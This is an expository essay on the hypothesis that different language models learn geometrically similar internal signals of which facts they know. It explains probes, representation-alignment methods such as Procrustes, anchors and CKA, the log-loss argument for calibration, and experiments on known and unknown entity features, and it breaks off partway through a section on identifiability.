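# Whether different language models independently learn the same internal representation of what they know

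## What the hypothesis claims and how models are compared

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It learns many facts in training, though far from all, and it often writes a fluent answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. Researchers have found that a model's internal numbers, read before the answer appears, often indicate whether it has learned the fact. The convergent-representation hypothesis, applied to this signal, holds that separately trained models develop geometrically similar versions of it. Supporters usually argue that this happens because predicting text well requires separating known from unknown information.

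The hypothesis depends heavily on the meaning of "geometrically similar", because two companies' models have no common numbering of their parts, so researchers can't compare the models' numbers directly. The hypothesis also matters in practice. A company that has built a detector of likely errors for one model can reuse it on the next only if something like the hypothesis is true.

### Two questions and a probe

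*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares a question about when the famous basketball player LeBron James was born with the same question about Wilson Brown, an invented player. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, declines to answer the question about Brown.

Both questions go through the model in the same way. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B) then processes them. At every layer, each token has an activation, or hidden state, which is a list of numbers (2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). One can treat the list as the coordinates of a point. Ferrando and colleagues used the activation at the last token of the athlete's name. For the trivia experiments in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and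 Louizos (2026) used the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these points. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns the score $w \cdot h + b$. To train one, a researcher runs hundreds or thousands of questions through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer, labels each question (say 1 for known and 0 for unknown) and fits the weights so that the questions labeled 1 score high. Training the probe does not change the model. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction a question lies. If the probe works, a question about LeBron James scores higher than one about Wilson Brown.

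The assumption that a property lies along a direction sometimes fails. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The survey also describes probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. They did poorly at telling black stones from white (62–75% accuracy), but reached 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone". So a failed probe may only mean that the experimenter picked the wrong property. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset.

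Most probe results in this area are reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, a probe might score three real athletes (the positive cases) 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three invented ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. It orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, failing only on 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

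AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen to separate known from unknown, which is useful when a probe is moved to a new model and all its scores shift up or down together. Accuracy depends on both the threshold and how common each outcome is. In the experiments in *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

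### Self-knowledge in a narrow sense

Self-knowledge here means information in a model's activations about whether the model knows an entity or can answer a question. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Ferrando and colleagues use it for internal representations of a model's own capabilities, and add that the kind they found may be specific to recalling facts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported comparable features in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They left open whether these features reflect a deeper awareness or just a plausible guess based on the names in the question. A guess would be enough for the hypothesis, as long as different models make it in the same way.

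Experimenters can't directly observe what a model knows, so they need a proxy. Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and prompted the model for several attributes of each. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model might correctly guess an attribute of an entity it knows nothing about, or know an entity but miss the attributes they tested. Discarding the partly known entities also makes the task easier than the one a working detector would face, since those cases are presumably the hard ones.

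Other experimenters label the answer. Usama and Chang recorded which of 800 reasoning problems each of their models solved, and trained probes to predict that model's successes and failures. Bakker and Louizos do the same for mathematics, using activations from partway through the solution. On multiple-choice trivia, however, one of their labels is which option is correct, which is the same for every model. A probe trained on that label predicts the answer to the question, so it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than a probe that predicts whether a particular model will get the question right.

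A third label is whether the model answers or abstains. Ferrando and colleagues identified abstentions by searching replies for stock phrases about lacking information or access to a database. Abstention is easy to observe, but developers train chat models to decline when they lack information, so the label reflects both what a model can recall and how it was later trained to respond.

These labels sometimes differ for the same case. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that Claude once hallucinated a paper's title because the author's name was familiar. The model had features for the author but could not recall the title. This case is known under the entity label but a failure under the answer label. Two probe results may disagree because they used different labels, so this is worth checking first.

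### Three claims of rising strength

"Models share a representation of what they know" can mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before it:

1. Readable signal: in every capable model, a probe trained on that model can tell known from unknown.
2. Transfer: once researchers have put two models in common coordinates, without using any labels about knowledge, a probe trained on one model works on the other.
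3. Shared function: the direction that the probe reads does the same job in both models, for example by making each of them decline questions that it cannot answer.

The hypothesis requires at least transfer between models. Finding a readable signal in every model would not be enough, because each model could still arrange that signal in its own way.

The condition about labels is important. Suppose two models have activations of equal width and each has a readable "known" direction. Some rotation will always map one direction onto the other, whatever the rest of the two spaces looks like. A researcher who used knowledge labels to choose the rotation could therefore make transfer succeed in every such case, and the success would show only that both signals are readable. If the researcher instead fits the alignment on the activations alone, matching them question by question, the "known" directions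 have no particular reason to line up unless they occupy corresponding places in the two geometries. Even then, transfer could succeed for a less interesting reason, such as both models failing on the same hard questions.

Testing for shared function requires a different kind of experiment, called steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. The direction found by reading activations need not be the one that works for steering. Park and colleagues (2024) proved that the two coincide under a suitable definition of the inner product between vectors, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's last layer. Ferrando and colleagues found that known and unknown entities separate best in the middle layers, which the proof does not cover.

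### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its relatives

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the general idea that separately trained networks converge. It proposes that neural networks, despite differences in objective, data and modality (such as text or images), are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The idea does not specifically concern a network's knowledge of its own limits.

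Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function $f$ that assigns a vector to each input. Its kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, where the brackets stand for the inner product. Two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels are similar, even if their vectors differ. To measure alignment, they mostly find each input's nearest neighbours in one model and count how many are also among its nearest neighbours in the other.

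The name alludes to Plato's cave. The training data are the shadows, and the models recover something of the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues say their hypothesis draws on the "Anna Karenina scenario" of Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the world itself.

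It is not obvious that the Platonic hypothesis extends to self-knowledge, because models differ in what they know about the world they share. A large model may recall a minor-league player about whom a small model has learned almost nothing. For the hypothesis to hold for self-knowledge, the two models would need to represent "known" and "unknown" in similar ways, even though they sort different names into those categories. The Platonic hypothesis allows for this but does not imply it, so the claim about self-knowledge needs its own evidence.

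The phrase "convergent representation hypothesis" is used loosely and has no single founding paper. The LessWrong essay *Varieties of Doom*, for example, uses it for the view that models above a certain scale learn similar features to represent their input, which is vaguer than what Huh and colleagues wrote. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a different endpoint, with models of every modality converging on the semantic structure of language. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly on the ground that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their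 observations, and warns that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. The modest reading is enough here because whether a probe transfers does not depend on the metaphysics.

### Why raw activations do not line up

Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it fixes what each neuron ends up doing. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) show this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They trained the same network several times on images of handwritten digits and plotted the outputs of its middle layer, which had only two neurons. The clusters of digits kept roughly the same distances from one another in every run, but the whole plot was rotated or reflected from one run to another.

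A made-up example shows how this affects a probe. Suppose each activation in model A consists of two numbers, with known entities at (1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) separates them, scoring known entities 1 and unknown ones −1. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, so known entities are at (0, 1) and unknown ones at (−1, 0). B contains the same information, with the same distances between points, but A's probe scores both groups −1, so its AUROC on B is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the rotation were 180 degrees, the probe would rank every unknown entity above every known one, and its AUROC would be 0.

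When a probe fails on a second model's raw activations, we learn almost nothing about whether the two models share a geometry. Rotating B's activations back by 90 degrees completely restores the separation, and so does rotating the probe to (1, 1) instead.

Models can also be compared without rotating anything, by describing each point by its angles to fixed reference examples, called anchors. Suppose two further questions, used as anchors, have activations (3, 4) and (4, −3) in A. The cosines of the angles between the known point and these anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. For the unknown point they are 0.8 and −0.6. In B the anchors have rotated along with everything else, to (−4, 3) and (3, 4), so the cosines are the same. A probe that takes these cosines as input therefore works on both models, and the anchor questions don't need to be labeled as known or unknown.

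Real models differ in width and number of layers, and no exact rotation connects them, so how much of the geometry they share has to be measured. In an early test, Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 English words in Word2Vec and FastText, two older systems that assign a fixed vector to each word. In raw coordinates, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01, which indicates almost no similarity. When the same words were described relative to 300 random anchors, the average cosine was 0.86. The systems agreed much less on fine detail than on this broad layout, with the sets of nearest neighbours overlapping by only 34% to 39%.

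### Three methods of comparison

Let both models process the same $n$ inputs. Write A's activations as a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and B's as a matrix $Y$. An alignment map is a transformation from the one space to the other. The strictest common choice is the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem, for which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the formula

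$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F .$$

The condition on $Q$ allows only rotations and reflections, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The best $Q$ is the rotation or reflection that brings A's points as close as possible to B's. It can be computed quickly by taking the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$ and setting $Q = UV^\top$. In the two-number example, this gives exactly the 90-degree rotation. A's probe $w$ then becomes the probe $Q^\top w$ for B.

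Some experimenters let $Q$ be any matrix, not just a rotation, so it can stretch some directions and shrink others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for caution. First, the relative sizes of different directions are consistent across networks and useful to them, so a comparison that ignores these sizes discards part of what the models share. Second, when there are at least as many neurons as examples, an unrestricted linear map can usually fit one model's activations to the other's perfectly, whatever they are. Language models have thousands of neurons per layer, so a good fit on a few hundred questions may not be evidence of similarity. The map has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

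The anchor method is the relative representation of Moschella and colleagues. Given anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and writing $e_x$ for the activation of input $x$, the new description of $x$ is

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big).$$

Each anchor gives one coordinate, so models of any width can be compared. Bakker and Louizos use the angle itself instead of its cosine, with 300 anchors for their trivia questions. They also join the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so they don't have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. A new model then needs only one unlabelled pass over the anchors before a frozen probe can run on it. The anchors have to be varied enough to be useful. In the toy example, an anchor at (1, 1) makes the same angle with the known point as with the unknown one, so using it alone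 would erase the distinction between them.

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) produces a score and no map. After subtracting each neuron's mean, so that the columns of $X$ and $Y$ average zero, Kornblith and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to building a table of similarities between inputs for each model, then taking the cosine between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

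The methods differ in which discrepancies between models they ignore:

| Method | Result | Ignores | Still sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | a rotation, and the distance that remains after it | rotation, reflection, order of neurons | overall scale, shifts of the whole cloud of points, uneven stretching; the map needs equal widths |
| Relative representation (cosine) | one coordinate per anchor | rotation, reflection, order of neurons, overall scale, length of each activation | shifts, uneven stretching, choice of anchors |
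| Linear CKA | one score | rotation, reflection, order of neurons, overall scale, shifts | uneven stretching, choice of inputs |

Some of these matter more than others for self-knowledge. If a model marked familiar names with longer activation vectors rather than a different direction, cosine similarity would miss the signal entirely, because it ignores length. Shifts are easier to handle because subtracting the mean removes them.

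CKA has the most serious limitation because it produces only a score, which leaves nothing to run a probe on. It is also a poor guide to any single direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a score from a finite sample applies only to the inputs in that sample. With only two inputs, CKA equals 1 for any pair of models that distinguish them. Kornblith and colleagues also show that the score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose that two models share one large pattern, perhaps the topic of the question, and that each also has a knowledge signal with a hundredth of that variance. If the two knowledge signals are unrelated, CKA is still 0.9999. If instead the knowledge signals match and the large patterns are unrelated, CKA is about 0.0001. A CKA score for whole activations can therefore neither establish nor rule out that two models share a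 representation of what they know. Carrying a probe from one model to the other gives much better evidence.

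## The argument that predicting text requires separating known from unknown

During pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, nobody tells the model which facts it knows. The developer shows the network a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Supporters of the convergent-representation hypothesis argue that this task is enough to produce a knowledge signal:

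1. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence in it.
2. A model therefore does best by being confident where its recall is reliable and hedging elsewhere.
3. To do this, it has to base its confidence on something that differs between the two situations.
4. So its activations must carry information about how reliable its recall is.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the formula for the penalty. Steps 3 and 4 are harder to specify, because activations can encode this information in several ways, some of which would give the hypothesis little support.

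### What a model gains by telling them apart

The penalty is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the penalty is $-\ln p$ nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). This is 0.01 nats for a probability of 99% and 4.61 nats for 1%.

Suppose a model's best guess is right a fraction $r$ of the time, and the model gives that guess probability $q$. Counting only whether the guess is right, its average loss is

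$$L(q) = -r \ln q - (1-r)\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative is zero at $q = r$, so the model does best when it is exactly as confident as it is accurate.

Now suppose that half the facts that come up are known, with a best guess that is right 95% of the time, and half are unknown, with a best guess that is right 5% of the time. Over all the facts together, the best guess is right half the time. The loss depends on how well the model can tell the two halves apart:

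| Model | Confidence in its best guess | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every fact as known | always 95% | 1.524 |
| Cannot tell them apart | always 50% | 0.693 |
| Sorts 80% of each half correctly | 77% or 23% | 0.539 |
| Sorts all of them correctly | 95% or 5% | 0.199 |

Perfect sorting saves 0.6931 − 0.1985 = 0.4946 nats per guess compared with not sorting at all. This is exactly the mutual information between $K$ (whether the fact is known) and $C$ (whether the best guess is correct):

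$$I(K;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid K),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average loss of an ideal predictor. In other words, the saving is the amount that the known/unknown distinction reveals about correctness. A crude signal already captures a bit under a third of it. This helps the argument, because training proceeds by small adjustments and would struggle to find a signal that paid off only once it was perfect.

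These figures cover only the right-or-wrong part of the loss. When the best guess is wrong, the loss also depends on how the model spread the remaining probability. If there are always 19 equally likely alternatives, this adds $0.5 \times \ln 19 \approx 1.47$ nats both for the model that sorts known from unknown facts perfectly and for the one that can't sort them, so the difference between their losses stays the same. If the likely alternatives differ between known and unknown facts, sorting also lowers this part of the loss, and the total reduction is larger.

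### Calibration as a by-product of pretraining

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Log loss rewards calibration, but a model can be calibrated without separating known from unknown. In the example, the model that is always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for the facts it knows and the facts it doesn't.

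Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for why pretraining produces calibration. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model assigns more than a certain probability, and let $\delta$ be the gap between how often the model generates texts in $A$ and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities so that they total 1 again. At $s = 1$, the loss changes with $s$ at a rate of exactly $\delta$, up to sign. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should therefore end up with a small $\delta$.

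Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak form of calibration. It checks a single threshold, and a model that gives every text the same probability passes. Real models provide stronger evidence. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

A model that could tell known from unknown might still make things up, because pretraining does not reward silence. Someone who writes a sentence about a person's birthday usually states the date, so a model that doesn't know the date does best by spreading its probability over many dates. Whichever date it samples comes out as a fluent statement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on such errors for calibrated models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about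 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The disagreement among the answers suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates.

Researchers at Apple extended the theory from tokens to meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Their explanation of why this confidence should match accuracy has three parts, with different levels of support:

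- They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its loss. One such adjustment is "whenever confidence is 70%, make every wording of the top answer somewhat less likely".
- They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. An earlier theorem supports a weaker version of this.
- They argue that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how its own answers would be distributed. What they prove is that a small circuit can make the adjustments, given the model's confidence at each point in the answer.

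The last part comes closest to self-knowledge. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely from the first token onward, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations, using trivia and mathematics questions and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models (those with pretraining only), including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics, the models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. This is consistent with the theory, since a model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out. The researchers also trained small add-ons to make Qwen2.5 base models state their answer distribution immediately. Where the add-on learned this easily, the model tended to be well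 calibrated.

This is good evidence that base models often have access to their own confidence before they answer. However, the theory shows that such access leads to calibration, whereas the argument for self-knowledge needs calibration to imply access. The model also only has to predict what it will answer, not whether the answer is right, although the two are closely linked in a calibrated model.

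### What a predictor has to represent

A more general result about prediction supports step 4. To predict as well as possible, a system must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures, even if both give the same prediction for the next token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. For an observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence began, the next digit after either "01" or "10" is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "01", however, the digit after next is certain to be 0, because "01" can only be the start of the pattern. After "10", it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit equally well but do worse on the one after it.

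The observer's belief state is the probability it assigns to each possible position in the pattern. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on such processes, then looked for a linear map from activations to the ideal belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal, which the map recovered from activations of 64 numbers. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. A second process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. For this process, distances in the transformer's representation followed distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

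By analogy, if two names warrant different degrees of confidence later in a text, they should produce different activations. But the analogy is loose, because these processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a language model would have to compress its belief states heavily. Prediction also doesn't require representing belief states linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without doing so.

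Even granting the theory's assumptions, I think the more serious gap is that it covers only one kind of ignorance. A belief state describes an ideal predictor's uncertainty given the text so far. A real model may also have failed to memorize a fact in its training data, and the ideal predictor does not share that ignorance. The result therefore does not show that a model must represent its own failures of memory, and that claim depends on the log-loss argument.

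Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help explain why a knowledge signal might appear on the last token of a name, before the model has to predict any particular fact. They identify two ways training can create a feature that does not help predict the next token. In pre-caching, errors on later tokens change what the network computes at earlier ones, because later positions use earlier activations. In circuit sharing, the same weights process every position, so a feature useful in one place also appears in others. When they blocked pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. They did not study knowledge signals, but both mechanisms would apply to them.

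### Features for known and unknown entities

The theory does not settle whether real models have a distinct signal for "known". Ferrando and colleagues found one using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and the researcher then checks what each feature responds to.

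Ferrando and colleagues collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, and labeled them by the rule described earlier. They scored each feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and picked the feature for which this was highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown entities, and discarded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

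The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature responds to Michael Jordan, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. The features separate known from unknown entities well on average, but in the Gemma models the unknown feature misses nearly half of the new songs.

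The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features, starting at the last token of the name. Adding the unknown feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known player. Removing the unknown feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known feature reduced them slightly and led the model to invent an answer about the nonexistent Wilson Brown. The unknown feature seems to work partly by weakening attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally use that attention to retrieve the entity's attributes.

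The autoencoders came from the base model, which is the most important detail for the argument from prediction. Training to decline questions comes later, yet a feature already present in the base model controls refusals. This suggests that pretraining created the feature and later training put it to a new use.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known feature did not reduce refusals. The steering was strong, at about twice the normal size of the activations, and its effect did not grow steadily with strength. For example, the unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 200 it replied that it lacked the information, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

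### From entities to single facts

A model may know where a player was born but not which teams he played for. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B had such mixed knowledge of 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data. They therefore labeled individual facts. A fact counts as known if more of the correct answer's tokens rank among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse holds. This definition of knowing is generous, since the model would rarely produce a token ranked 400th. Like the entity labels, the fact labels contrast the extremes.

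They trained linear probes on the activation just before the answer, in Gemma 2 and in Pythia, a set of open models from the research group EleutherAI. On held-out facts, the results were:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 0.820 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.564 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 |
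| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 |

The smallest Pythia model has almost no readable signal. Its accuracy looks respectable only because one label is much more common than the other. Among the larger models, size makes little difference to AUROC. The signal in Gemma 2 2B depends somewhat on context. Accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.791 when an unrelated sentence came before the question, and to 0.650 when other facts about the same entity did.

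EleutherAI also published snapshots of the Pythia models taken throughout training, so Tamoyan and colleagues could check when the signal appears. They probed Pythia 1.4B every 5,000 steps up to step 143,000. At the start, the probe did no better than the baseline. Its accuracy on the training facts then rose quickly and leveled off, while its accuracy on held-out facts rose more gradually. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that the signal emerges early, but the evidence for this timing is weak because even the finished model's probe beats the baseline by only 0.028.

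Early emergence would fit the argument from prediction, since even a crude signal lowers the loss. But it would not show that the reduction in loss created the signal. Tamoyan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how next-token training teaches a model to encode this signal. Rofin and colleagues have a method for tracing a feature to the training errors that produced it, but it requires retraining the model, which is very expensive for a large one.

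### Objections and replies

**A model can make uncertain predictions without a separate "unknown" signal.** Suppose the name LeBron James triggers a stored association that makes "Akron", his birthplace, more likely. An invented name triggers no such association, so the model falls back on how often each town appears in such sentences. Its prediction is then suitably spread across many towns, although no part of the network has computed "unknown". *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a related mechanism, in which some neurons make the output less certain and pull it toward general token frequencies. These neurons can adjust confidence for any kind of text.

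Step 4 of the argument would still hold in this case, but for an uninteresting reason. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) shows in an idealized setting that the representation feeding a model's output acts as a coordinate for its next-token distribution. Anything that determines this distribution also determines the model's output confidence, so a probe on the last layer might recover only that confidence.

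The best reply comes from the features that Ferrando and colleagues found, which are in the middle layers, respond to the name itself, and work for four types of entity. The researchers also tested whether the features merely track how predictable a token is. On a large sample of web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the current token never exceeded 0.07 in any of the three models. They found no substantial correlation with uncertainty about the next token either. The features are therefore unlikely to be simple detectors of surprising tokens. The test is weaker evidence against the fallback mechanism, because it did not measure how widely the model spreads its answers to questions about each entity.

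A model might also plausibly develop a separate signal because one variable attached to a name could regulate confidence about birthplace, birth date and team. But prediction does not require a separate signal. The log-loss argument establishes that the information is useful, while the evidence for a distinct, linear signal comes from experiments with a few models. The argument as it stands also does not explain why two models would encode the distinction between known and unknown in the same way.

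Training rewards a model for matching its training text, even when the text is false. If most texts repeat a misconception, the model lowers its loss by repeating it confidently. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training data as one source of false answers. On a question about such a misconception, a signal of reliable recall would mark the answer as known even though it was wrong.

This limits the signal's uses more than it damages the hypothesis, which is about recall. For a birthplace or a film's director, the usual answer in the training text is generally right. Models may also learn something about truth itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that as Pythia 6.9B trained, memorization of facts jumped first, and then a linear signal for whether the surrounding text was true climbed steadily. However, whether a passage is true and whether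 the model can recall a fact are different properties, and a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may pick up some of each. Common misconceptions are a good way to test which one a probe is detecting.

**Later training can undo the calibration.** The theory covers training with log loss, but developers usually follow pretraining with methods that optimize something else. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version further trained on preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and one fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks also encourage guessing. They give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when uncertain scores better than an otherwise identical one that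 gives that answer.

A model can keep an internal signal of what it knows even when its answers lose calibration. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities, although its features distinguish them from known ones. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature, active before the answer, that separated wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73 even after they excluded every question the model declined to answer. The same feature responds to news reports that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

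These results show that some signal survives later training, but not how much. The score of 0.73 is well below the 0.90 that Tamoyan and colleagues obtained on Gemma 2 2B. But the models, labels and methods all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to chat training. Running the same probe on the same questions before and after chat training would measure the loss directly.

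## The argument that the same training task produces the same geometry

The log-loss argument explains why a language model would track what it knows, but not why two models would arrange that information the same way. Suppose two models hedge equally well. One shifts its activations in the same direction for every known name, whether the name belongs to an athlete or a song. The other shifts them in one direction for athletes and a perpendicular direction for songs. The angle between the athlete and song shifts is 0 degrees in the first model and 90 in the second. Rotation preserves angles, so no rotation can make the two arrangements match. The convergent-representation hypothesis holds only if something in training leads both models to the same arrangement.

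### Three pressures toward one solution

Huh and colleagues propose three such pressures. One is the multitask scaling hypothesis, that fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten, so models that have to do more tasks have fewer designs available. Predicting text amounts to an enormous number of tasks, including predicting anything a text might state about a name, such as a birthplace, a team or a year. A knowledge signal that regulates confidence about all of these has to reach every computation that retrieves them. This rules out designs that work only for birthplaces, but still allows separate directions for athletes and songs.

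Under the capacity hypothesis, a best representation exists and larger models get closer to it, so two large models end up near the same optimum while two small ones may differ. This applies only partly to self-knowledge, because a model at the optimum would have absorbed everything it could use from its training text and would have few failures of memory left to signal. It would still encounter names that never appeared in the text, like the invented Wilson Brown. Larger models might therefore converge on a signal for names they have never seen but not on one for half-remembered facts, which is more important for detecting errors.

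Capacity alone would not be enough, since a large network can compute the same outputs in many ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favor simple fits to the data, which they argue grows with the size of the network. One direction for all names is simpler than a separate direction for each of four entity types, and Ferrando and colleagues did find features that work for all four types they studied. But they had searched for such features, so their result does not show that models lack separate features for each type. Simplicity also doesn't determine whether a network marks the known names, the unknown names or both.

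The evidence for these pressures concerns whole representations. Among 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which inputs are close neighbors, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether this score indicates weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

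### When equal predictions fix the representation

Identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals, makes part of the argument exact. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, analyze models that predict the next token $y$ after a text $x$ by the rule

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

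Here $f(x)$ is the network's final activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector of the same length that the model stores for token $y$. Standard transformer language models have this form.

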